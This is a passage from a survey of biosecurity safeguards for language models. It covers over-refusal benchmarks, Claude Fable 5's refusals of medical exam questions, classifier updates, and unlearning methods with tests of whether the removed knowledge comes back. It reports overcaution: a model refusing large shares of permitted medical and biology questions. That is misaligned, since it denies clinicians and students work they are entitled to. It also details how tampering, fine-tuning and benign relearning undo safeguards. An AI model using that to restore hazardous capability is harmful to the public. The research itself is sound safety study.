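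The two benchmarks have very different harmless sets. BioTIER's set contains textbook biology, ordinary laboratory techniques and high-level questions about sensitive subjects. The routine tasks in BioSecBench-Refusal are professional research, often with dual-use features, and Wintermute and colleagues say that an ideal agent might sometimes refuse one. Some of these tasks would probably fall into BioTIER's middle band, where refusing a general user is the correct response. Refusing the same task could then count as a success on BioTIER and as over-refusal on BioSecBench-Refusal.

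The hazardous sets also differ in how visible the hazard is. BioTIER mostly tests whether a safeguard will refuse a hazard stated in the prompt. The constructed threats test whether it can detect a hazard that is not apparent from the request, so a filter that checks only the request is unlikely to catch it. A low refusal rate on these tasks is therefore evidence of poor detection more than of a permissive policy. An agent's task also has many steps, and a refusal at any step can end the task.

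These differences could explain the whole disagreement, but this is an inference because nobody has applied one benchmark's rules to the other's tasks. If it is right, BioTIER's encouraging result on over-refusal applies to students and curious members of the public, but not to working biologists, whose requests resemble the routine tasks.

### Medical questions and Claude Fable 5

Doctors and medical students can run into the same safeguards. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, July 2026) compares Fable 5, two earlier Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-5 on eight medical tests. It scores answers against fixed keys and counts refusals separately from wrong answers. Fable 5 refused a substantial share of the questions on six of the eight tests.

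| Test | Material | Refused by Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | US medical licensing questions | 222 of 1,273 (17.4%) |
| PubMedQA | Questions about research abstracts | 200 of 1,000 (20.0%) |
| MedXpertQA, text | Specialist examination questions | 305 of 2,450 (12.4%) |
| MedXpertQA, images | Specialist questions with clinical images | 32 of 400 (8.0%) |
| PathVQA | Questions about tissue images | 71 of 171 (41.5%) |
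| RareBench | Diagnosis of rare diseases | 1,115 of 1,122 (99.4%) |

Fable 5 scored 79.7% on MedQA when refusals were marked as wrong, well below its predecessors. On the questions it answered, it scored 96.6%, the best result of the four models. The other three refused at most 0.4% of the questions on the text tests. Someone who saw only the 79.7% score might conclude that the newer model had lost medical knowledge.

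The refused licensing questions were not especially difficult. The other three models all correctly answered 215 of the 258 questions that Fable 5 refused or got wrong. About 92% of the refusals came from the basic science part of the examination, which made up only 45% of the questions Fable 5 answered. The pattern was different on RareBench, where Fable 5 was far more likely to refuse cases of inherited metabolic disorders in children than cases of autoimmune diseases in adults. However, it answered two and refused one of three cases of the same inherited disorder from the same source. When the researchers repeated the 1,115 refused RareBench cases with a plainer prompt, Fable 5 still refused 91% of them.

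Okonkwo and colleagues could observe only the service's replies, so they leave open whether the refusals came from Anthropic's biology classifier acting far outside its stated scope or from some undisclosed safeguard. Each figure comes from a single run, so the study can't measure how much the refusals vary from one attempt to the next.

The paper contrasts its results with Anthropic's statement that the safeguards trigger in under 5% of sessions. The two are not comparable, because Anthropic's figure covers sessions on every subject, including programming and office work. If 4% of all sessions concerned biology, the safeguards could block every one of them and still trigger in under 5% of sessions.

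Anthropic's account makes the broad classifier the more likely explanation. In its June launch announcement, the company warned that most requests related to biology and chemistry would go to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 7 August, says the company intentionally launched the model with "almost all biology queries blocked". It accepted a high number of false positives so that people in other fields could use the model sooner. This fits the refusals of basic science, but it doesn't explain why queries about one rare disease got through and those about another did not.

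Okonkwo and colleagues also found it odd that none of their 1,945 refused questions had gone to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's developer documentation, *Refusals and fallback*, offers an explanation. Software that contacts the model directly receives a refusal unless it asks for the substitute model. Anthropic's own apps switch models automatically, but testers can miss the change. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Anthropic's programming tool recorded the switch in a separate log and not in the answer, so evaluators who did not search the logs could attribute one model's answers to another.

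The August announcement also introduced a new classifier. Anthropic rewrote the rules for permitted and restricted content, consulted experts on the changes and retrained the classifier on new examples. In Anthropic's tests, biology-related switches to a weaker model fell by about 85%. The announcement does not mention Okonkwo and colleagues, who tested the safeguard before this change. If the reduction applied equally to examination questions, Fable 5 would now refuse under 3% of MedQA, but Anthropic did not publish a rate for such questions. It also did not publish how many hazardous requests the new classifier misses.

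The update helped researchers less than clinicians and students. Fable 5 still handed over requests on virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic acknowledged that it was not yet usable for professional biology research. As a safety margin, the classifier also blocks some requests that are very probably harmless. By September, the company's documentation described the volume of false positives in the biology category as low. Life scientists who need more can apply for access through a verification program, which Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes as the route to the models' advanced capabilities.

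### When nobody can establish intent

Better classifiers will remove some of these errors, such as the refused examination questions. Others will remain because the correct response depends on who is asking and why. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) shows that even the operator of a service can find out little about users' identities and purposes.

The company reviewed 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 distinct research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable dual-use potential. The review covered a selected group of users, so the count can't be used to estimate how common such work is among all customers.

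The five disrupted biology cases mentioned earlier come from this report, and all involved working scientists. Anthropic banned the accounts because the users had got around its ban on use in certain countries and some had disguised the purpose of their work. But it does not claim that any of them meant harm, and it withheld their names and institutions because identifying them could expose them to harm. Outsiders therefore can't check its reading of the evidence.

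The classifier's results in these cases were mixed, partly by design. It blocked a request for help with a grant application on enhancing a virus. In another case it restricted a researcher's work on a dangerous virus to Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, the two lenient models in BioTIER's results. Anthropic judged that these weaker models gave only limited help. Its policy is to guard the most capable models most heavily, which is a reason not to treat every low refusal rate as an equal failure.

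The classifier did not block the work in the other three cases. One was research into weakening a virus, which can also show how to preserve or strengthen it. The other two involved toxins and had largely medical aims. Anthropic had designed the classifier to keep novices away from known weapons, but this was expert work on new compounds that might become medicines or poisons.

Anthropic concludes from these cases that a classifier alone cannot both allow the benefits and prevent the harm, and that access to the most advanced biology should depend on verified identity and institutional affiliation. The company has an interest in this conclusion because it sells such access, but the conclusion also follows because people with opposite aims can type the same request.

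Verifying users' identities and purposes also has limits. Anthropic points to the Soviet biological weapons program, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic science or defense work. Researchers who believed this could have passed an identity check and honestly described a harmless purpose.

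## Unlearning in trained models: scores before and after

Unlearning is meant to remove hazardous knowledge from a model's weights, whereas refusal training and blocking classifiers leave it there. Researchers judge the result by giving the model the same tests before and after unlearning.

### The two-part objective

Most methods minimise some version of the sum from the opening section:

L = L_forget + α·L_retain

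Here α is again the weight on the retain loss. The methods differ mainly in their choice of L_forget.

The simplest unlearning method is gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training. If the model gives probability p to the next token of a forget-set text, ordinary training lowers −ln p and gradient ascent raises it. But −ln p has no upper limit, so training can keep raising it by damaging the model further. *Distinguishable Deletion* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the objective also makes particular words less likely without specifying which others should become more likely, so the model may produce gibberish or inventions. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) reports that gradient ascent brings WMDP scores close to guessing, but that the model also loses much of its score on MMLU, the general exam. When both scores fall, a low WMDP score is poor evidence that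 the forgetting was selective.

An unlearning method can also ruin a model's ability to hold a conversation while removing little of the hazardous knowledge. When Li and colleagues applied an older method called LLMU to Zephyr-7B, the model's score on the conversation test MT-Bench fell from 7.33 to 1.00, the lowest possible score. Its accuracy on the WMDP biology questions was still 59.5%, about four percentage points lower than before.

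### How RMU works

RMU acts on a model's internal processing rather than on the words it produces. A language model processes text in a stack of layers. Each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes the list to the next layer. Like an arrow, the list has a direction and a length.

The researcher picks one layer, draws a random direction u that stays fixed throughout, and chooses a number c that sets the length of a target arrow. For each token, let h stand for the activations in the model under training and h₀ for those in the original model. Then

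L_forget = average of ‖h − c·u‖² over the forget set

L_retain = average of ‖h − h₀‖² over the retain set

where ‖ ‖² is the squared distance between two arrows. Minimising the forget loss drags the activations on hazardous text toward the same meaningless target, and minimising the retain loss holds the activations on benign text where they were.

Suppose a layer had only two numbers per token, with u = (0.6, 0.8) and c = 50, so the target is (30, 40). A forget-set token at (1, 2) adds 29² + 38² = 2,285 to the forget loss, while a retain-set token that has drifted from (1, 2) to (1.5, 2) adds 0.5² = 0.25 to the retain loss. With α at 1, the drift would barely affect training, so α has to be large.

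Li and colleagues found that later layers have difficulty processing unusually large activations. In Yi-34B, the size of the activations on hazardous text rose sharply after about 200 training steps, while activations on general biology and computing text stayed close to those of the original model. They changed the weights of only three layers, the chosen one and the two before it, and alternated between biology and cybersecurity text during training.

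The original method, called CUT in the March 2024 version of the paper, used a computed direction meant to move the model toward the state of a novice in the subject. Further experiments showed that the direction didn't matter and that the benefit came from increasing the vector's length, so the team switched to a random direction and named the simplified method RMU. This casts some doubt on what the method removes, because if a random direction works as well as one meant to represent a novice, the model is probably losing its ability to follow the text rather than returning to a beginner's understanding of it.

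### The 2024 scores

The CUT results below come from the March 2024 version of the paper, and the RMU results come from the revised version of May 2024. The unmodified models' WMDP scores differ slightly between the two versions because the team removed some questions before the revision. Figures in brackets are corrected for chance.

| | WMDP biology before | WMDP biology after | MMLU before | MMLU after |
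|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, CUT | 65.5% (54%) | 29.3% (6%) | 58.5% (45%) | 57.0% (43%) |
| Yi-34B, CUT | 76.3% (68%) | 30.9% (8%) | 72.9% (64%) | 69.0% (59%) |
| Zephyr-7B, RMU | 63.7% (52%) | 31.2% (8%) | 58.1% (44%) | 57.1% (43%) |
| Yi-34B, RMU | 75.3% (67%) | 30.7% (8%) | 72.6% (63%) | 70.6% (61%) |
| Mixtral-8x7B, RMU | 74.8% (66%) | 34.0% (12%) | 68.2% (58%) | 67.1% (56%) |

Both methods removed most of the measured biology knowledge, and RMU lowered general knowledge scores by one or two points. RMU also slightly reduced conversational ability as measured by MT-Bench, where Zephyr-7B's score fell from 7.33 to 7.10 and Yi-34B's from 7.65 to 7.59.

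The scores after unlearning are lower than lack of knowledge alone would explain, because the options contain so many cues to the right answer that a model that had never studied the subject should score well above 31%. RMU seems to have removed the ability to exploit these cues along with the facts, which fits the idea that the model can no longer process text that resembles the forget set.

The choice of forget set may also have helped. For biology, it included the research papers that the experts had used to write the WMDP questions, so the test measured forgetting of material very close to what the training had targeted. A developer who had to guess which papers mattered might see a smaller drop in score.

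### The loss in virology

RMU lowers scores in two MMLU subjects much more than it lowers the MMLU average. The table gives the scores before and after RMU for two subjects close to each target.

| | College biology | Virology | College computer science | Computer security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 68.1% → 63.2% | 52.4% → 25.9% | 50.0% → 49.0% | 65.0% → 45.0% |
| Yi-34B | 88.9% → 84.0% | 57.2% → 22.3% | 63.0% → 57.0% | 84.0% → 46.0% |
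| Mixtral-8x7B | 82.6% → 81.3% | 50.0% → 34.3% | 64.0% → 67.0% | 80.0% → 58.0% |

Scores on college biology changed little after unlearning, but scores on introductory virology fell, even though the questions are written for students rather than weapons specialists. Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B dropped to about chance level in virology, and Mixtral-8x7B's corrected score fell by more than 60%.

The average hardly moves because MMLU covers 57 subjects. If each counted equally, Zephyr-7B's fall of 26.5 points in virology would lower the average by less than half a point. Li and colleagues argue that some mainly offensive knowledge, such as the history of past biological weapons programs, could be removed without much effect on countermeasures or general biology. They may be right, but RMU's effects were not limited to that kind of knowledge.

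The choice of retain text largely explains which knowledge the model kept and which it lost. The team had assembled a retain set of general biology papers, excluding the forget-set papers and anything that matched keywords for the topics of the questions. But RMU worked better when the retain text was quite unlike the forget text, because similar text tended to reteach the model what it was supposed to lose. The team therefore used encyclopedia articles, which did almost nothing to preserve the model's knowledge of virology.

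Text similar enough to the hazardous material to protect ordinary virology may also restore some of the hazardous knowledge. The keyword exclusions also explain how activations on general biology text could look healthy in the team's own check. That text came from the unused retain set, which left out the subjects most at risk.

*Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) introduces harmless "boundary" questions that are close to the WMDP questions but concern legitimate research. A language model curated and evaluated them, and a human expert checked the cybersecurity set. The biology set therefore relies more on a model's judgment of what is harmless, which is itself in dispute.

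*RA$^2$* (2026) tests whether text about hazardous topics makes an unlearned model fail harmless questions in the same prompt, a loss that ordinary exams cannot reveal. One version puts a hazardous question before a harmless one, which may be about something as remote as abstract algebra, and marks only the answer to the harmless one. Another replaces a wrong option in a medical question with the name of a virus, leaving the correct answer unchanged. An unlearned model that could otherwise answer the question might fail because the nearby text has disrupted its activations. A doctor who pasted in a virology abstract and then asked about something else could encounter the same problem.

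### Early evidence that the knowledge was gone

A model may work out an answer internally without outputting it, so Li and colleagues also tested the unlearned models with linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict the correct option from a weighted sum of a layer's activations. For each layer, they trained a probe on half of the WMDP biology and cybersecurity questions and tested it on the other half. The probes did only slightly better than guessing.

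If the model had merely learned to give a wrong letter, a probe should have found traces of the right one, so this result is good evidence against that explanation of the low scores. But a linear probe can miss information that the activations encode in a more complicated way, and RMU corrupts the activations the probe relies on. Knowledge could remain in the weights of later layers and go undetected because those layers receive an input they cannot use. This is a serious possibility because RMU changed the weights of only three layers, and the same paper found that fine-tuning could restore the cybersecurity score.

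The team also ran an automated search for prompts that would make Yi-34B answer one biology question and one cybersecurity question. The search quickly succeeded against the unmodified model, which had refused both questions when asked directly. After more than seven hours, it had still drawn only gibberish from the unlearned model. This suggests that prompts found this way could not easily repair the damage inside the model. Two questions and one kind of attack are too few to show that no prompt could, and the experiment did not test an attacker who changes the weights.

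### Circuit breaking

Circuit breaking uses a similar technique to prevent harmful replies rather than remove knowledge. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, replaced the forget set of hazardous papers with examples of harmful replies. They trained the model so that its activations on these replies become perpendicular to the original ones, which makes its output incoherent if it starts to comply. The loss is the cosine similarity between the new and original activations, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular, and negative values count as 0. Unlike RMU, this method doesn't require finding a suitable length for a target vector. The retain set contains ordinary conversations and harmless requests that sound harmful, and for Llama-3-8B it also contains refusals, to preserve the model's existing tendency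 to refuse. Averaged over ten test conditions, nine of them attacks, Llama-3-8B's rate of compliance with harmful requests fell from 38.1% to 3.8%, while its MT-Bench score barely changed, from 8.05 to 8.00. The requests covered many kinds of harm, so the result does not show how much hazardous biology the model still knew. Schwinn (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, found that the original tests may have overestimated the method's robustness.

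### Methods from 2026

Researchers still use RMU as a baseline, but their papers often report worse results for it than the original paper did in 2024. The table compares the original result with two later reruns and with the newer methods from the papers that reran it. All scores on Llama-3.1-8B use a smaller set of WMDP biology questions, from which other researchers had removed duplicates. Figures in brackets are again corrected for chance.

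| | Model | WMDP biology before | WMDP biology after | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU, 2024 | Zephyr-7B | 63.7% (52%) | 31.2% (8%) | 58.1% (44%) | 57.1% (43%) |
| RMU, 2026 rerun | Zephyr-7B | 64.6% (53%) | 25.6% (1%) | 58.5% (45%) | 49.4% (33%) |
| EUA | Zephyr-7B | 64.6% (53%) | 25.7% (1%) | 58.5% (45%) | 52.6% (37%) |
| RMU, 2026 rerun | Llama-3.1-8B | 64.0% (52%) | 26.7% (2%) | 65.1% (53%) | 45.5% (27%) |
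| RMU with CIR | Llama-3.1-8B | 64.0% (52%) | 27.9% (4%) | 65.1% (53%) | 63.7% (52%) |

On Zephyr-7B, the 2024 run ended about six points above chance and lost one point on MMLU, while the rerun reached chance and lost nine points on MMLU. Removing the last few points of hazardous knowledge may lower MMLU the most, though the two runs could also differ in their retain text and settings. Either way, comparing methods is not very informative unless they have all removed a similar amount of hazardous knowledge.

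*SAUL* (2026) tunes every method until Zephyr-7B's average over the biology and cybersecurity questions is close to 25%, and then compares MMLU scores. The paper's own method scored 54.2% on MMLU. A competing method designed to resist relearning scored 41.4%, with almost the same biology and cybersecurity average. The methods differ in several ways, so the gap cannot be attributed to any single part of SAUL.

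EUA, short for Energy-based Unlearning Alignment, is the method that Yang and colleagues propose for combining erasure with refusal. It starts from the raw scores z that a model assigns to every possible next token before turning them into probabilities. In its simplest form, the energy is

E = −ln Σ e^z

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The energy is low when the model rates at least one continuation highly, which the paper treats as a sign that the model has an answer, and high when it rates none of them highly. Training raises the energy on the forget set above one limit and keeps the energy on the retain set below another. Both limits come from the original model's own scores, because energies differ widely between models. When someone uses the finished model, the system averages the highest energies in the reply. If the average exceeds a threshold midway between the limits,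 the system replaces the reply with a refusal.

Energy is an imperfect measure of knowledge. Adding the same number to every raw score changes the energy but leaves all the probabilities, and therefore the answers, unchanged. A model's energy could in principle rise from low to high without the model forgetting anything. The fall in Zephyr-7B's WMDP score to 25.7% shows that EUA did more than raise the model's energy, at least as measured by a multiple-choice test.

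EUA retained about three more points on MMLU than the rerun of RMU. It led the next best method in the paper by a little over one point, which is less than the reported spread of about ±2.5 points.

The results for refusal come from a different test, TOFU, which consists of questions about invented authors. EUA identified every question it was meant to refuse. With Llama-3.1-8B, its replies to those questions scored 8.7 for language quality, compared with 6.1 for the unmodified model and 0.3 for RMU, which produced gibberish. But separating one invented author from another is probably easier than separating hazardous virology from ordinary virology. *Mark, Don't Erase* makes a more demanding comparison, between a model's refusals on WMDP biology questions and its refusals on MMLU's virology questions.

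The largest gain in the table comes from Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR), which changes how training alters the weights and is used with an existing forget loss. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested RMU on Llama-3.1-8B with and without CIR. RMU alone cut the model's chance-corrected score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by about half and raised its loss on encyclopedia text by 30%. With CIR, the hazard score was only about a point higher than with RMU alone, while the corrected MMLU score fell from 53% to 52% and the loss on encyclopedia text rose by 1%.

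CIR removes the dominant directions from each weight update before applying it. *RepSelect* (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, 2026) explains why this should protect benign knowledge. The researchers ran biology text from the forget set through Llama-3.1-8B and found the directions along which the activations varied most. The 50 strongest directions also accounted for 36% of the variation on benign text from the same domain. Translated into words, the strongest directions gave common English words such as "the" and broad terms such as "virus" and "RNA", while the weaker ones gave narrower topics specific to the forget set. An ordinary unlearning update mostly changes the strong directions, so it damages knowledge a virology student needs and has little effect on the specialist knowledge it targets.

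RepSelect, the method in that paper, collects the weight changes from one pass through the forget set, shrinks their strongest directions, and applies the result in a single update. By default it shrinks the 512 strongest directions, each in proportion to its strength, so a direction ten times as strong as the weakest of the 512 is reduced to a tenth of its size.

The paper also fixes the amount of damage and measures how much forgetting each method achieves, the reverse of the usual comparison. Training stops once the model's next-token probabilities on 128 encyclopedia passages have moved a set distance from the original model's. On Llama-3.1-8B, RepSelect was the only method to achieve meaningful forgetting of WMDP biology within this limit, and across the models tested its MMLU scores stayed within 1–2% of the originals. Sondej and colleagues measured forgetting by the probability the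 model assigns to the correct answer on 95 held-out questions, so their results can't be compared with the accuracy scores in the table.

This makes RepSelect look much more precise than RMU. RepSelect's retain set also matched the hazard more closely, since it was benign web text from the same domain. However, encyclopedia passages and an MMLU average are weak checks on that precision, because RMU did well on general measures like these in 2024 while removing almost all of Zephyr-7B's knowledge of introductory virology.

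## Tests of whether unlearned knowledge comes back

After RMU, Zephyr-7B scored not far above chance on the WMDP biology questions. The model may have lost the facts, or it may still hold them in weights that its disrupted layers can no longer use. The score straight after unlearning would be the same in either case, but further training can distinguish them because it can restore access to stored facts but can't teach the model facts that are missing from the training text.

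### Hiding and removing

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give removal an exact meaning. Take a question whose answer nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. The right answer is 1948. Now imagine that history had gone the other way, and that the developer had trained the same model on texts that gave 1949. The trained weights, θ, would be slightly different. If an unlearning method U really removes the fact, the weights after unlearning, U(θ), should not differ in any predictable way between the two histories. With Y standing for the answer, treated as a random quantity, the condition is

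I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Here I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If the two years are equally likely, the uncertainty about Y is one bit. If the weights contain no information about the year, the whole bit remains and I is 0. If someone can use the weights to name the right year nine times in ten, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the weights still contain 0.53 bits of information about the year.

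The definition applies only to facts that nobody could work out from other knowledge. Anyone who knows what the WHO is can rule out that it was founded a million years ago, and unlearning the founding date shouldn't change that. Refusal training doesn't meet the definition because it leaves the answer in the weights.

### Retraining on some facts and testing others

Nobody can calculate *I* directly for a model with billions of weights, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with an experiment. The developer collects facts that the model knows, none of which follows from the others, and unlearns all of them. The tester randomly divides the facts into two parts, T and V, retrains the unlearned model on T alone, and then asks it about V. Since T contains no clues to V, any knowledge of V that reappears must have stayed in the weights after unlearning.

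Retraining on T can help the model recover the facts in V because the same unlearning procedure acted on both. If the procedure blocked all the facts in a similar way, training that unblocks some will tend to unblock the rest.

The result is a recovery rate:

recovery rate = (unlearned model's accuracy on V after retraining on T) / (original model's accuracy on V after retraining on T)

The original model gets the same retraining because practice with quiz questions can raise a score by itself.

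Suppose a model has learned the dates of 500 historical events, and its developer tries two ways of unlearning them. Set T contains 400 of the events, including the opening of the Suez Canal in 1869, and set V contains the other 100, including Amundsen's arrival at the South Pole in 1911. Every question has four options, so guessing scores about 25%. Both unlearned versions start at 27% on V. After retraining on T, they score 74% and 26% on V, while the original model scores 80% after the same retraining. Dividing by that 80% gives recovery rates of 92.5% and 32.5%. The first method had only hidden the dates, because learning when the Suez Canal opened doesn't reveal when Amundsen reached the Pole.

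Deeb and Roger's formula uses raw accuracy, so even pure guessing produces a recovery rate well above zero. The second version's 32.5% therefore does not mean that a third of its knowledge survived. Correcting both scores for chance gives rates of 89% and 2% in this example.

The method works only if the facts used for retraining (T) don't help the model work out the facts it is tested on (V). If T included the outbreak of the First World War in 1914 and V asked for the year of Archduke Franz Ferdinand's assassination, retraining could teach the model the answer, and the tester would mistake new learning for hidden knowledge.

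WMDP doesn't meet this requirement as published, because some of its questions are near-duplicates and others use a common template to test a skill. Deeb and Roger removed the template questions by keyword and the near-duplicates with software that compares meanings. They set the duplicate filter so strictly that most of the questions it discarded were not real duplicates. After both steps, 785 of the 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions remained. They left out all 408 chemistry questions, partly for simplicity, so their results do not cover chemical weapons or explosives.

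### At least 88% came back

Deeb and Roger tested three unlearning methods, mainly on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. The methods were RMU, gradient difference (gradient ascent on the forget set combined with ordinary training on the retain set), and training on wrong answers. The researchers used plain sentences to unlearn the facts but multiple-choice questions to retrain and test the model. They limited each method to a 5% loss of accuracy on the material the model was supposed to keep.

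For knowledge from pretraining, the recovery rate was above 88% for every method. This held for the dates of twentieth-century events, for groups of MMLU subjects and for the deduplicated WMDP questions. Correcting for chance lowers the rate. If the original model scored 60%, for example, a raw rate of 88% would become 79%. Each score averages two runs of 157 questions each and has a margin of error of up to 5.5 points.

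Deeb and Roger tested whether the retain loss was keeping the methods from removing the knowledge. They made RMU much stronger on the historical dates, until the model's accuracy on the retained material fell to 25%, no better than guessing. Retraining still brought the dates back, even though unlearning had made the model useless for other purposes.

The date questions also give the clearest evidence that the facts themselves had survived, because their answer options are four years, which offer few stylistic cues. WMDP's answer options share such cues, so retraining on some of its questions could restore the model's ability to spot them as well as any hidden knowledge.

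Deeb and Roger also checked that their test could detect knowledge they knew was hidden. They taught a model invented birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, until it scored 98%. They then made it unlearn the birthdays by changing only the second half, and its score fell to 35%. The facts must still have been in the first half, which had not changed. Retraining on T raised the score to 83%.

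A high recovery rate is therefore strong evidence that the knowledge was only hidden. A low rate is weaker evidence that it was removed, because a method might hide each fact in a different part of the model, and unblocking T would then do little to unblock V. The test also can't be applied to a skill such as programming, which nobody can divide into independent facts.

### Facts learned late are easier to remove

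The tester can be sure that invented birthdays are independent of one another. A model that had never seen any of them scored at most 31.2% on V after training on T, not far above guessing. But the model has to learn the birthdays by fine-tuning, and this changed the results. RMU still had a high recovery rate, but the other two methods had rates below 35%, about what guessing would produce, even though they had only hidden knowledge from pretraining.

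Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easy to reverse, though they tested only one set of fine-tuned facts. In an earlier version of their study, they had concluded the opposite. A reviewer then asked about duplicate names, and a few people in the list turned out to have two different birthdays. Once the researchers replaced the duplicates, most of the information no longer came back after those two methods.

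Two popular benchmarks, TOFU and MUSE, first insert the knowledge that a method then has to remove. TOFU uses facts about invented authors, and MUSE uses news articles and books. A method could do well on both and still fail to remove virology knowledge that a model learned from many documents in pretraining. Sondej and colleagues avoided both benchmarks for this reason.

### Safeguards under further training

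*An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) found that a small amount of fine-tuning, even on unrelated text, restored most of a model's score on hazardous biology questions, whether the model had undergone unlearning or refusal training.

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) compared eight unlearning methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They measured how far the WMDP biology score recovered when testers could only write prompts, and when testers could also alter the model. The table shows five of the methods. Representation rerouting is the circuit-breaking technique, here applied to biology text. RepNoise pushes activations on harmful text toward random noise. ELM trains the model to imitate a model that lacks knowledge of the subject, and TAR trains it against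 simulated tampering. Figures in brackets are corrected for chance.

| | After unlearning | Highest with prompts | Highest with changes to the model | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 70% (60%) | 75% (67%) | 71% (61%) | 7.8 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% (1%) | 28% (4%) | 66% (55%) | 7.6 |
| RMU | 26% (1%) | 34% (12%) | 57% (43%) | 6.8 |
| RepNoise | 29% (5%) | 30% (7%) | 65% (53%) | 7.1 |
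| ELM | 24% (−1%) | 38% (17%) | 71% (61%) | 7.6 |
| TAR | 28% (4%) | 29% (5%) | 36% (15%) | 1.2 |

Prompts alone recovered little of the unlearned knowledge, so unlearning may be useful in a closed model that customers can't fine-tune. Unlearning gave much less protection when testers could change the weights, and 16 steps of fine-tuning undid leading methods. Part of the recovery could be new learning, because some of the fine-tuning used biology papers on the unlearned subjects, but a model is unlikely to learn a specialist subject from scratch in 16 steps.

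TAR is the exception in the table. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced TAR and described it as the first method to withstand the paper's own demanding tests. TAR also held up best in the comparison by Che and colleagues, but the resulting model often struggled to write fluently and scored 1.2 out of 10 on MT-Bench. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Qi and others overturned earlier conclusions about the durability of RepNoise and TAR by varying the test conditions. In its own trials of six defenses, the model ended up more harmful than at release in all 72 runs.

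Studies like these are hard to compare because each uses its own models, data and scoring. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026) built a common framework and applied nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models, five of which had extra defenses. They scored replies to harmful requests from 0 to 1 for how compliant, specific and convincing the replies were. They counted tampering as successful only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge exam. Otherwise, a tester could mistake a broken model for a dangerous one. One version of Qwen3-8B looked very harmful, but its exam score had fallen from 59% to 18%.

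Every model's safeguards failed under at least one kind of tampering, with worst-case harmfulness scores above 0.74. Two of the nine kinds were ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data, which also weakened the safeguards. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the average harmfulness score was 0.35 after harmless fine-tuning and 0.85 after malicious tampering. The TAR defense lowered the worst-case score by 0.12, but the model's exam score was only 18%, compared with 45% without TAR.

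In a separate experiment, a defense called Booster cut one model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 when the researchers weakened the tampering, but it was largely ineffective against full-strength tampering. A defense that passes a weak test may therefore still fail a stronger one.

TamperBench measures whether a model refuses harmful requests, and it acknowledges that it did not study defenses that work by keeping the model ignorant. Its results are what one would expect of safeguards that leave the knowledge in place. They don't show how much biology an unlearned model can recover.

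### Relearning from harmless text

A company that downloads an unlearned model and fine-tunes it on its own documents may accidentally bring back hazardous knowledge. Researchers call this benign relearning, and it would be easier to avoid if they knew which harmless texts cause it.

Harmless text was usually thought to restore forgotten knowledge only if it was about a related topic. This view rested largely on BLUR, a benchmark by Hu and others that sorts harmless texts by how close they are to the forgotten subject. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) noticed in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* that the sets of text differed in size, so some models had received more training than others. When they trained on every set for the same number of steps and recorded the highest recovery at any point, the advantage of closely related text largely disappeared. On WMDP, loosely related text restored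 nearly as much knowledge as closely related text. In a test about Harry Potter, even "Lorem ipsum" filler worked about as well as passages about the character.

Yoon and colleagues propose that sentence form matters more than topic. They measured the similarity of two sentences as

similarity = 1 − d / L

where d is the smallest number of single-character edits that turns one sentence into the other, and L is the length of the longer one. They then made a model forget ten of TOFU's invented authors and tested whether it could still give their full names. One retraining set asked other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born, and had an average similarity of 0.23 to the test questions. The other asked for the full names of different authors and had a similarity of 0.45.

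The second set restored more of the forgotten names with all three unlearning methods. In one comparison, it needed only a few steps, while the first set restored none even after many. This is surprising because questions in the first set can contain the names the model is supposed to produce, while the second set is about other people. The result fits the idea that unlearning had suppressed a way of answering and left the names in the model.

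Yoon and colleagues suggest rewording the forget set in many ways before unlearning, so that the suppression does not depend on one sentence pattern. In their tests, this reduced benign relearning and preserved more of the model's usefulness. But the main experiments used facts inserted by fine-tuning, and the effect of sentence form may differ for hazardous biology learned in pretraining.

### Knowledge left in the hidden states

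Retraining changes the model under test, so it is always somewhat unclear how much knowledge the new training added. Researchers can instead leave the weights unchanged and examine the model's activations (hidden states). Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, trained a small decoder for each layer to write out answers from that layer's activations. They trained the decoders on 80% of the forget-set questions and tested them on the other 20%.

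The researchers turned the WMDP biology multiple-choice questions into open ones and had a language model grade how much knowledge each answer leaked. With three of the four unlearning methods, Zephyr-7B's normal output leaked almost nothing, yet the decoders recovered a substantial amount from its inner layers. RMU scored lower on the multiple-choice questions than two of the other methods (31.2% compared with about 42%), but it leaked substantially more in this test. The failure of the probes in the original RMU study was weaker evidence of removal than it seemed, because those probes could only pick one of four options, while the decoders could write an answer in words.

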